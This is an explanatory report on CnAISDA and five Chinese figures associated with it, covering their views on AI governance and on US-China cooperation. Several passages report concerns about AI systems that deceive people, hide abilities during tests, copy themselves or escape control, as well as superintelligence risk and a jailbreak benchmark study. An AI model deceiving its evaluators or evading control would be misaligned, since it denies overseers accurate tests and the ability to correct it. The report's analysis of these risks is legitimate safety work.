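# Key figures associated with CnAISDA: Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi

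## CnAISDA and the people publicly linked to it

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese institutions that acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. These institutes are government-backed bodies that study, test for or help reduce the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit in England, and ten jurisdictions had one by the time CnAISDA debuted in Paris in February 2025.

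The association launched without a named director, and much of its influence comes from the people around it. The five people mentioned most often in connection with it are Fu Ying, a former diplomat; Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; Zhang Ya-Qin, a technology executive turned academic; and Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. Some are closer to the association than others, and Zhang has no documented tie to it.

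### A network without an office of its own

The British institute began with about £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff. Like its American counterpart, it tests models from companies in its own country. CnAISDA does no such testing itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest study of the association, describes a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad. CnAISDA's structure is closer to that of the Canadian, French and Indian institutes, which also spread the work across existing organisations.

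CnAISDA's members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, a state-linked think tank) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID, a body under the industry ministry). CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy already run their own evaluations of AI models. CCID, unlike the other members, has little record in AI. Singer and colleagues guess that it either provides support services, as it does for industry associations, or represents the development side among the safety specialists.

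Tsinghua is the hub of the association, whose address and telephone number are both at the university. Five days before the launch, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, also found Tsinghua listed as the main contact on an English-only website with several dead links.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could see no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October article for AI Frontiers by the same three researchers (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), reported that nothing had changed. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a commentator who attended the summit, called CnAISDA "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body".

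There is no public sign that this has changed since. The most recent evidence is a closed-door workshop that the association organised in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, with more than 70 participants, some from British, American, Dutch, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations. The write-up by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), lists the same eight members and does not mention a secretariat, staff or budget. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units. The association still seems to be a network that relies on its members' staff, though it could have a small, unannounced office.

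CnAISDA has stayed active. Its website was still online on 1 April 2026, when MIRI, an American research institute concerned with extreme AI risk, accessed it for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). When China proposed the intergovernmental body that became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected the new body to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. WAICO was established in Shanghai in July 2026. At the workshop that same month, CnAISDA still presented itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes, but it is too early to tell whether WAICO will replace it.

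### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA introduced itself on 11 February 2025 at a one-day official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event. The Tsinghua institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that more than 60 specialists took part, over 150 people registered and the online audience passed 140,000. Participants received a six-point initiative on international cooperation.

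Xue Lan chaired the event and described the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, meant to represent the Chinese side in dealings with the others. Guangming Online's *"人工智能技术及其应用进展"专题边会在巴黎举行* (2026), a reposted Chinese report of the day, calls Andrew Yao's speech the keynote. In this mild speech, Yao said that AI was advancing at an astonishing pace, with the Chinese company DeepSeek leading the way in low-cost large models, and that this brought new possibilities and many risks. Yao thought that cooperation on safety already had a sound foundation and that Chinese safety research was booming. Asked about developing countries, Yao proposed sending their students and scholars to technologically advanced places to learn.

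Three other Chinese speakers covered standards, law and technology:

- Wei Liang, vice president of CAICT, argued that China was already making progress on AI safety through technical standards and voluntary industry commitments.
- Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, argued that AI legislation should balance innovation and regulation, with safety rules creating good conditions for development and never serving as an excuse to sacrifice it.
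- Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, argued that research on large models aims at machines that think like people, that current systems stand between the second and third of five levels on that path, and that safety needs strategies for models, individuals and nations.

The foreign guests gave the sharpest warnings. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted powerful systems to pass safety reviews before deployment, as medicines and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said that the risk of losing control of frontier AI depends on coordination among the few countries that have the technology. In the organisers' summary, none of the Chinese speakers went that far. The summary may have softened their remarks, and Yao has given much starker warnings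 elsewhere, so the mild tone may reflect the occasion more than the speakers' views.

### One Chinese word, two English ones

The organisers' report gives CnAISDA's name as "China AI Development and Safety Association" in its headline and as "China AI Safety and Development Association", the official English name, in its last paragraph. The headline version follows the order of the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name reverses "development" and "safety", drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

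The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security", as in *guojia anquan* (national security) and *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity). DigiChina points out that Chinese policy thinking about AI *anquan* has its own history, including a framework that CAICT published in 2018, which predated today's international AI safety community and addressed somewhat different concerns.

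Translators render *anquan* as "security", "safety" or both. In July 2025 the association hosted a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI event. CGTN's *Live* (2025), from the state broadcaster, gave the session's theme as "AI Development and Security", while *Special Edition*, from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, called it the "Development and Safety Plenary". A set of voluntary company commitments released there, which Secrss reprinted in both languages, has a single *anquan* in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English one. A Chinese expert quoted in English on "AI security" may therefore have meant safety, and vice versa.

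Singer and colleagues suggest that the English name puts safety first to appeal to foreign audiences, while the Chinese name keeps development first for audiences at home. That is plausible, but the choice may have needed little calculation. Balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so any official reader would expect the Chinese name to pair the two. An English name that starts with "AI Safety" matches the names of the bodies CnAISDA was set up to talk to. The association has given no public reason that would settle the question.

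"Association" may have been chosen for a more practical reason. Singer and colleagues think it could help avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and did not include China among its ten members. The wording was not fixed at first; Fu Ying used "Network" in a newspaper article that week.

### How close each of the five stands

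The association's website is the closest thing to a membership list. In February 2025 it listed ten "experts" but not their roles, according to DigiChina. Elmgren and colleagues name four people featured there: Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT, Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi. They introduce these four as "other leaders" after discussing Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, which implies that Yao and Xue are also on the site. Fu apparently is not, since the same researchers had written in June that the site did not mention her. That leaves four of the ten experts unidentified in both accounts.

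| | Website in 2025 | Reported role at CnAISDA events | Other link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Yes, by implication | Chaired the launch; spoke in July 2025 and July 2026 | Heads an institute that co-organised the launch |
| Andrew Yao | Yes, by implication | Keynote at the launch; spoke in July 2025 and July 2026 | Heads an institute that co-hosted the 2026 workshop |
| Zeng Yi | Yes, by name | None found | Professor at a member institution in 2025 |
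| Fu Ying | No | None found | Presented the association in public |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Not among the names identified | None found | Shares an academic committee with Yao |

Xue Lan and Andrew Yao have the firmest ties to CnAISDA, since there is evidence of their involvement from the launch to the summer of 2026. Xue is dean of both the Institute for AI International Governance and Schwarzman Scholars, an international master's programme at Tsinghua. He specialises in policy for emerging technologies. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's expert committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. At the 2026 workshop he spoke on how to assess national AI capabilities.

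Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and is dean of the university's School of Artificial Intelligence. The institute is home to the undergraduate "Yao Class", whose graduates have gone on to many of the country's leading AI start-ups. Yao opened the 2026 workshop by describing his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models. Xu Wei, his deputy at the institute and one of the website's experts, also spoke there about benchmarks.

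Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2024 U.S.-China People's Dialogue*, a former ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom. In 2025 she led Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She led the Chinese scholars at the Paris summit, according to China-US Focus' *Cyber Security*, and presented CnAISDA on a panel there and in the *South China Morning Post*. Elmgren and colleagues call her CnAISDA's primary public spokesperson.

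Yet Fu Ying was not on the website or the organisers' list of distinguished guests at the launch, and no document lists her as holding a post in the association. The evidence supports calling her a "public advocate" but little more. Her centre co-hosted the July 2026 workshop, which adds an institutional link to the personal one.

Zhang Ya-Qin's connection is weaker still. He is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a former president of the search company Baidu. He was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science commissioned by the British government. Singer and colleagues mention him only in that advisory role and leave him out of their profiles of the people who built CnAISDA. He sits with Yao on the academic committee of Xue Lan's institute, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (*Academic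 Committee*). He could still be one of the four unidentified experts, but without the full list, it would be wrong to treat his views as the association's.

Zeng Yi appears on the website, but he came to the subject independently. By 2023, when Global Times interviewed him, he was running the Center for Long-term AI while holding a chair at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. In June 2024, eight months before the Paris launch, he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". That September he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, and presented the network as roughly comparable to an AI safety institute.

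There is too little evidence to conclude that CnAISDA grew out of Zeng's project. Singer and colleagues write that several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were bidding at the time to become China's safety institute. A website under the same Chinese name also appeared by September 2024, with no person or organisation attached to it. Zeng was evidently using the name well before the official launch, but it is unknown whether he coined it or picked it up from plans already in circulation.

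He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which opened in September 2024. Neither Beijing-AISI nor a similarly named Shanghai body launched in July 2024 is a member of CnAISDA, though the names are easily confused. Singer and colleagues liken Beijing-AISI to a safety institute for the Beijing municipality and think it tests Chinese models. But according to a description hosted by Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, it aims to share its work with provinces and cities across China.

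Zeng was instead linked to CnAISDA through the Institute of Automation, where he was a professor in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* likewise lists him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as co-leader of a World Internet Conference report on AI safety and governance. Statements from Beijing-AISI are attributable to Zeng and that institute, and CnAISDA has no evident part in them.

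## Fu Ying and Xue Lan on international cooperation

The six-point initiative from the Paris launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese, is the closest thing to a shared position among the people around CnAISDA. Its first point would make the United Nations the central platform for consultation on AI governance, with safety institutes working alongside it to discuss shared risks and exchange good practice. That point also contains the initiative's most ambitious aim, which is that countries should know what the most advanced AI systems are and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.

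Much of the rest is conventional. The initiative calls for joint action against disinformation and against terrorists and criminals who use AI. It also calls for shared safety standards, an international research network, and help from the leading AI countries for those with less capacity. It goes further on extreme risks, asking scientists and governments to agree on red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviour that AI systems should never have, and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

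The Chinese text has no word for "thresholds" and calls only for early warning about such systems. This commits its backers to less, because anyone can issue a warning, but a threshold requires people to agree beforehand on what to measure and when to act. Neither version specifies who would do the measuring, who would receive the warning or what the recipients would then have to do.

### Fu Ying's third level of concern

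The day after the launch, Fu (2025) published *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an op-ed in the South China Morning Post. She described two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety, then added a third. The first is the use of AI today in fields such as finance, healthcare and city management, where rapid adoption has created problems that need regulation and technical fixes. The second is future risk and how countries can deal with it together. The third is geopolitical interference. Fu argued that American efforts to block China's technological progress had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation just when humanity most needed it.

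Interference fits oddly with the other two because it is not a harm from AI itself, but makes harm harder to prevent. Fu's reason for including it dates from a 2019 conversation in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She told them that people should be able to keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity, but that if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

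Fu repeated this at a panel in Paris on 10 February 2025, and the strength of the claim depends on the version. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, quotes her as saying that the probability of the machine winning "will be high". In the Chinese text from her own centre, CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, the probability would only be greater, which matches the op-ed and is easier to defend. (CISS is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.)

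Fu did not explain in any detail how rivalry would help the machines, but Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, later suggested one way. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the centre, she argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A cyber incident that nobody ordered could then look like escalation. This is a good argument for keeping lines of communication open, but it does not show that cooperation would keep AI under control. A developer could lose control of a system in its own laboratory even if the two governments got along well.

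Cooperation also has risks that the op-ed leaves out. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warn that expert talks could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable a country's systems are. According to Singer and colleagues, American policymakers also worry about spreading such knowledge, and showed little interest in technical work with CnAISDA in 2025.

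The op-ed is also one-sided about who is to blame. Fu was franker about China in person. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* quotes her as saying that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems".

Statements on AI that Fu definitely made in 2026 are hard to find. The nearest is Fu's undated essay in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, which mentions a Chinese policy framework of September 2025. In the essay, Fu again calls on China and the United States to cooperate, and criticises the "sitting U.S. administration" for restricting China's technology and showing little interest in joint governance. But the essay's latest example of American AI policy is a government meeting with technology executives in May 2023, so parts of the text probably date from the Biden years. This makes it weak evidence of Fu's views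 on Donald Trump's policy.

### From the 2019 principles to the Brookings dialogue

Fu also worked on AI in other ways in 2019, besides her conversation with Kissinger. Singer and colleagues report that she led the drafting of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable. In October, her centre and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Diplomats call this format "track 2" because the participants are experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments.

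The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks, and the two teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams discussed AI-enabled weapons early on. In her essay, Fu describes work on shared norms, such as building the laws of war into these weapons and banning their use against civilian infrastructure like nuclear power plants and large dams.

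Much of the later work has been about vocabulary. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each side wrote its own definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, had more than 40 participants. According to CISS (2026), the topics included how to grade AI risks, misuse by non-state groups, and the terminology of "loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

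Ten new terms in about a year and a half is slow, and the two sides have not had to agree on a single definition because their glossaries are parallel. The work is still useful because a warning about "loss of control" could do more harm than good if the government receiving it understood the term differently from the government that sent it.

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments recognise that AI could cause escalation neither wants. This is a more modest basis for cooperation than Fu's appeal to common humanity, but probably a more durable one, because the talks have outlasted several bad periods in relations. Her centre has moved in the same direction. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

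### The dispute with Yoshua Bengio over open models

Fu shared the Paris panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. She thanked him for the report, which she called "very, very long" and had not finished reading. They disagreed mainly over open-weight models, often loosely called open source, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies mostly favour this approach, and DeepSeek's model had just made it famous.

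Fu argued that openness gives people better opportunities to find and solve problems, and that "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology. According to the BBC, he conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek than in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Both points can be true, because Fu was talking about accidental faults and Bengio about people with bad intentions. But Fu's argument doesn't address what happens after someone finds a fault. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once. A developer that has released the parameters can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the old copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. Her position is also hard to reconcile with the Paris initiative, whose Chinese text calls for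 the means to curb the "distribution" of dangerous models. With an open-weight model, any such check would have to come before release.

Bengio's reply also has gaps, at least as the BBC reported it. He does not explain how outsiders can check a closed model when its owner decides what they may see, or establish how much harm open release adds, given that criminals can misuse closed models too.

Fu's position may be less absolute than it sounds in English. The Chinese version of her remarks limits the case for openness to "the present stage" (现阶段), but the English version, CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), lacks this qualification. The qualification leaves room to hold back a future model that is too dangerous to release, though she did not say what would end the present stage.

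Commercial and diplomatic interests make that harder to settle, because a government that sees downloads of open models as a source of influence has a reason not to restrict them. Xue Lan has proposed using the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models as the basis for training programmes in other countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants more open models to counter China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

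### Xue Lan's four structural problems

Xue Lan focuses less than Fu on the relationship between the two powers and more on the institutions that would have to carry out an agreement. In 2024 he was the lead drafter of a report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. A public good benefits everyone once it exists, including those who did not help provide it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others.

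The idea returns in Xue's article of October 2026, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The state and opportunities of global AI governance"), which Lightning News, a Shandong broadcaster's news service, published on the Sina portal. Xue argues that the debate has moved on from whether to govern AI to who writes the rules and how to enforce them. He sees four structural problems:

- **Fragmentation.** The UN has legitimacy but lacks the resources to act, the AI summits set agendas that bind nobody, and industry self-regulation has no public accountability. The system lacks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to carry things out.
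- **Rival blocs.** The leading countries treat AI governance as part of their technological competition. The European Union, under commercial pressure, has put off its rules for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.
- **A widening divide.** A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and talent. Poorer countries have little say in the rules, and models trained mainly on English and a few other languages end up defining their cultures for them.
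- **Safety principles without technical backing.** Countries test frontier models, the most capable of their time, by different methods and do not recognise each other's results.

The public-good argument applies to the last of these. Xue writes that the world is short of the technical goods that safety requires, such as common standards, joint research and mutual recognition of evaluations, under which one country accepts safety tests done in another. Without them, nobody can check one country's conclusions about a model against another's.

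Xue severely criticizes American policy, although the passage on rival blocs does not name the United States. He accuses the technological leader of deregulating at home while using export controls and exclusive alliances abroad, and of presenting a technology blockade as governance. He also objects that safety institutes have divided into camps. He says the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is not inclusive, and that India has responded by planning a separate network for the Global South.

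Americans who support the restrictions respond that they protect a lead that matters for security. ABC News reports that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and that Trump has warned that regulation could let China overtake the United States. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, continued limits on China's access to advanced chips, and cooperation with China on the pace of progress. Xue cites a recent essay by Amodei, apparently the same one, as evidence of alarm about losing control of AI, but does not mention its support for chip limits.

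Xue is right that the international network of safety institutes started without China, but at that point China had not officially presented an institute that could take part. The two camps have also had some contact. Singer and colleagues point out that the British institute had approached Chinese organisations and that Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on adversarial testing.

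A bigger weakness is that Xue attributes none of the four problems to China. The article presents Chinese policy, including Xi Jinping's July speech, only as a solution to them. But Singer and colleagues found that the quality and nature of safety evaluations by CnAISDA's members were sometimes unclear, which would hinder mutual recognition whatever the United States did.

### Three layers and the rules between them

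Xue proposes a division of labour. The UN, which has the widest membership, would concentrate on core tasks such as helping countries build capacity. International standards bodies and national research institutes would handle technical questions, including mutual recognition of tests. The major powers or small groups of countries would discuss the most sensitive matters among themselves.

This gives the UN a narrower job than the Paris initiative did, but Xue still values it highly. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he said the UN can bring states together and that those that ignore its decisions can face moral condemnation. He described WAICO as a complement that would turn ideas into action.

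The original part of the scheme is Xue's "interface rules" (接口规则) for passing results from one layer to another. These rules would have to settle how the UN comes to recognise a standards body's method for testing models, and how a deal between major powers becomes a rule for everyone. Xue does not answer these questions, but he warns that without answers, dividing the work will only make the fragmentation worse.

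Xue wants WAICO to start with a framework for mutual recognition of safety tests, and suggests working groups on weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. But he also gives the job of mutual recognition to standards bodies and research institutes, and he doesn't say which of these organisations would have the final say.

His view of the major powers, or at least his emphasis, also shifted within a few months. In the July interview he saw little reason to expect more from the United States. In the October article he expected Beijing and Washington to make a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models a priority in their first round of official talks. He considered such a system technical and non-political, and a way to build basic strategic trust.

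### A worked example: a model that finds software flaws

Xue's example of Anthropic's Mythos, which he describes as able to discover cybersecurity vulnerabilities on a large scale without human direction, is a good test of the scheme. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that current frontier models have already found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Such a model can help defenders repair software or attackers break in. Suppose that an American company discovers this ability in a new model before releasing it.

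First, the company would notify the American government, which would notify the Chinese government through the system Xue proposes. He does not say which office in each government would be responsible. Two researchers at Fu's centre have been more specific about what such an arrangement needs. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao calls for naming the responsible departments and deciding which incidents require notification, and Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

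Notifying China of the new ability would reveal how far American models had advanced, which is the kind of disclosure Guest and Williams warn about, so it is hard to agree with Xue that this would be non-political. The message could leave out the flaws and the method for finding them, and it might still help Beijing interpret a sudden wave of cyber incidents, the danger Xiao described.

The middle layer would handle the next step, testing. A standards body would set the method and national institutes would apply it. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could test the model in the United States. In China, one of the CnAISDA members that run evaluations, such as the Beijing academy, would do the testing.

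The Chinese testers would probably not get access. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models in China, and the Beijing academy is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. Mutual recognition would therefore require China to trust an American result that its own experts could not repeat. If the model were Chinese and open-weight, American testers could download it and check for themselves. This supports Fu's argument, although attackers could also have downloaded the model by then.

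Finally, someone would have to warn other countries, since hospitals and power grids in many of them may run the same vulnerable software. The UN could reach almost every government, but Xue gives it no emergency role, and WAICO covers only its members. There is no interface rule for this step, so Washington and Beijing would decide when other countries learned of the danger, and each might prefer to wait until it had repaired its own systems.

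Xue's article also does not propose a threshold for when a test result would oblige a government to warn others. A model that finds one serious flaw is probably not enough, but one that finds thousands clearly is. The English version of the Paris initiative had asked for thresholds of this kind 20 months earlier.

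## Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi on the risks of advanced AI

In September 2024, before the Paris launch, all five figures signed a statement in Venice that defines early-warning thresholds as levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. The Venice meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about extreme risks.

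The three scientists among them, Yao, Zhang and Zeng, have all put their names to warnings that AI could lead to catastrophe. Yao and Zeng also agree that advanced AI comes without any guarantee of safety, but they draw different conclusions from this.

### Yao and the missing guarantee

In Yicai's July 2025 interview *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao says that safety will matter even more once artificial general intelligence arrives (usually meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). He thought it was coming faster than expected. One reason he gives for his concern about safety is that large AI models lack the theoretical guarantees that conventional algorithms often have. Computer scientists can prove, for example, that a sorting program will put any list in order.

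Sun (2024) reports that at the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao quoted Alan Turing to the effect that nobody can predict what machines will do. That year Yao also warned that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing.

By June 2025 Yao was warning of a more specific danger. MIRI quotes him as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He also called for attention to existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. Deception is a particular problem for testing, because a model that can recognise a test could behave well until it is over, and its developers would then release the model believing it to be safe.

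At CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026, Yao sorted the risks of frontier AI into three categories: misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. The summary by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University does not define these terms. "Long-horizon" could refer to AI agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, or to a gradual loss of control over years. "Cognitive erosion" presumably means that people who leave their thinking to AI get worse at it.

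Yao argued that no country can achieve AI safety in isolation, and that trust has to come from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. This openness would help with honest mistakes and with governments that suspect each other of rigging results, but much less with the deceptive models he warned of in 2025. If a model hides a dangerous ability during a test, a second laboratory that repeats the test exactly will probably miss it too. The Venice statement, which Yao signed, acknowledges that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, and says developers should provide more than test results.

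Yao is also enthusiastic about AI. On the day of the workshop, he told another audience in Shanghai that applying AI to almost any field could produce surprising results, according to China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026). He expected the easy gains for scientists to end, but only because AI would keep raising the standard for publishable work. He thought that people who learned to work in teams with AI would do best, and that even Tsinghua and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could fall behind if they adapted too slowly.

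He also predicted a breakthrough in education within three to five years, with students spending less time on memorisation and drill and more on critical thinking, empathy and complex collaboration. This is in tension with his worry about cognitive erosion, because drill may be part of how people learn to think critically. The two views are compatible if schools choose carefully which tasks to hand over to AI, though that choice is difficult.

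Yao has trained so much of China's AI talent in the Yao Class that he has probably done as much as any academic in the country to speed up a technology he thinks could be disastrous. But safety research needs people with the same training. He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Yao's institute, signed the Venice statement alongside him. Judging which effect is larger would require figures on how many of Yao's graduates work on safety and how many work on making models more capable.

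### Zhang, the convener

Zhang's position is easiest to trace through the joint texts, several of which he helped bring about. He convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 with Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, participants warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity".

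The statements Zhang has signed since repeatedly describe two ways AI could cause disaster. People could use it to build weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks, or AI systems could deceive their makers, copy or improve themselves, and escape control. He has endorsed binding red lines, proof of safety from developers before release, and far more money for safety research.

In October 2025 he went further and signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. This is a striking position for a former president of Baidu whose institute exists to bring AI into industry. Still, signing a statement shows that someone accepts it, but gives little indication of which of its risks worries them most or which proposals they would fight for.

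Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, and Zeng represented China on its international expert panel. The report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies, so these roles commit them to less than the joint statements do.

### Zeng on present tools and future superintelligence

In July 2023 Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on AI. He described a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, for different reasons. *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reproduces his speech.

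Zeng attributed the short-term risk to current AI, which he called a set of information-processing tools without real understanding. He argued that these tools can exploit human weaknesses and that people have not found a way to protect themselves. He did not explain how this would lead to extinction, but his examples suggest it could happen through war. He wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons and effective control over every AI-enabled weapon, and he thought that automating diplomacy could be catastrophic. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", because the model has no "I" and the phrase encourages people to trust it too much.

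The long-term risk comes from superintelligence. Zeng said that nobody has given such a system a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. In a 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, he said that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants.

Zeng proposed a Security Council working group of experts on short-term and long-term challenges. He also suggested that, in the long term, people may need to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment. His reasoning seems to be that a superintelligence would have little reason to look after weaker beings if its makers never did. But a system could learn from kinder humans that people value kindness without valuing it itself, so better behaviour would not remove the need for technical work on the goals of AI systems.

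Zeng's institute in Beijing does some of that technical work. In 2025 it published PandaGuard, a framework for studying jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. The researchers tested 19 attack methods and 12 kinds of defence on 49 language models, and used several methods to judge whether the answers were harmful. No defence was best on every measure, and the judging methods gave conflicting results often enough to affect the safety scores. These findings are evidence that current safeguards are patchy and difficult to measure. The study covers misuse through prompts, so it provides little evidence about whether a superintelligence would protect anyone.

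Zeng was still pessimistic in 2026. In late April, he told a Capitol Hill meeting convened by Senator Bernie Sanders that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence from posing catastrophic risk. Xue Lan also spoke at the meeting.

### Does it follow that AI should never decide?

Zeng made a broader argument at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report by the news site Guancha, quotes him as saying that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically safe, and that this means people should never use AI to help them make decisions. (The Chinese literally has "mathematically possibly safe", probably a garbled version of "provably safe".)

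A fair reading of Zeng's argument is that no AI can be proved fully safe, so AI should never make the final decision. Taken literally, his conclusion would also rule out asking a model for advice, but he can't have meant quite that, because in the same report he describes AI as a tool that should assist people without replacing their decisions.

The premise is plausible if "fully safe" means safe in every situation. Mathematicians can prove that a program has a property only once someone has defined that property precisely, and nobody has a precise definition of "harmless" that covers hospitals, stock markets and wars. A proof would also depend on assumptions about the world that might be false.

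The conclusion does not follow from this alone. Nobody can prove that a surgeon or a general is safe either. If a lack of proof disqualified a decision-maker, nobody could decide anything. Zeng needs a further premise about why unproven machines are worse than unproven people, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Responsibility.** A court can punish a negligent doctor, and a doctor understands what death is. Zeng leans on this idea himself. He told the Security Council that AI cannot be a responsible agent, and said in Beijing that people who want to give up their responsibility will lose control.
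- **Shared faults.** Two doctors usually make different mistakes. A million copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day.
- **Irreversible harm.** People can correct most bad decisions afterwards, but they cannot take back a nuclear launch.

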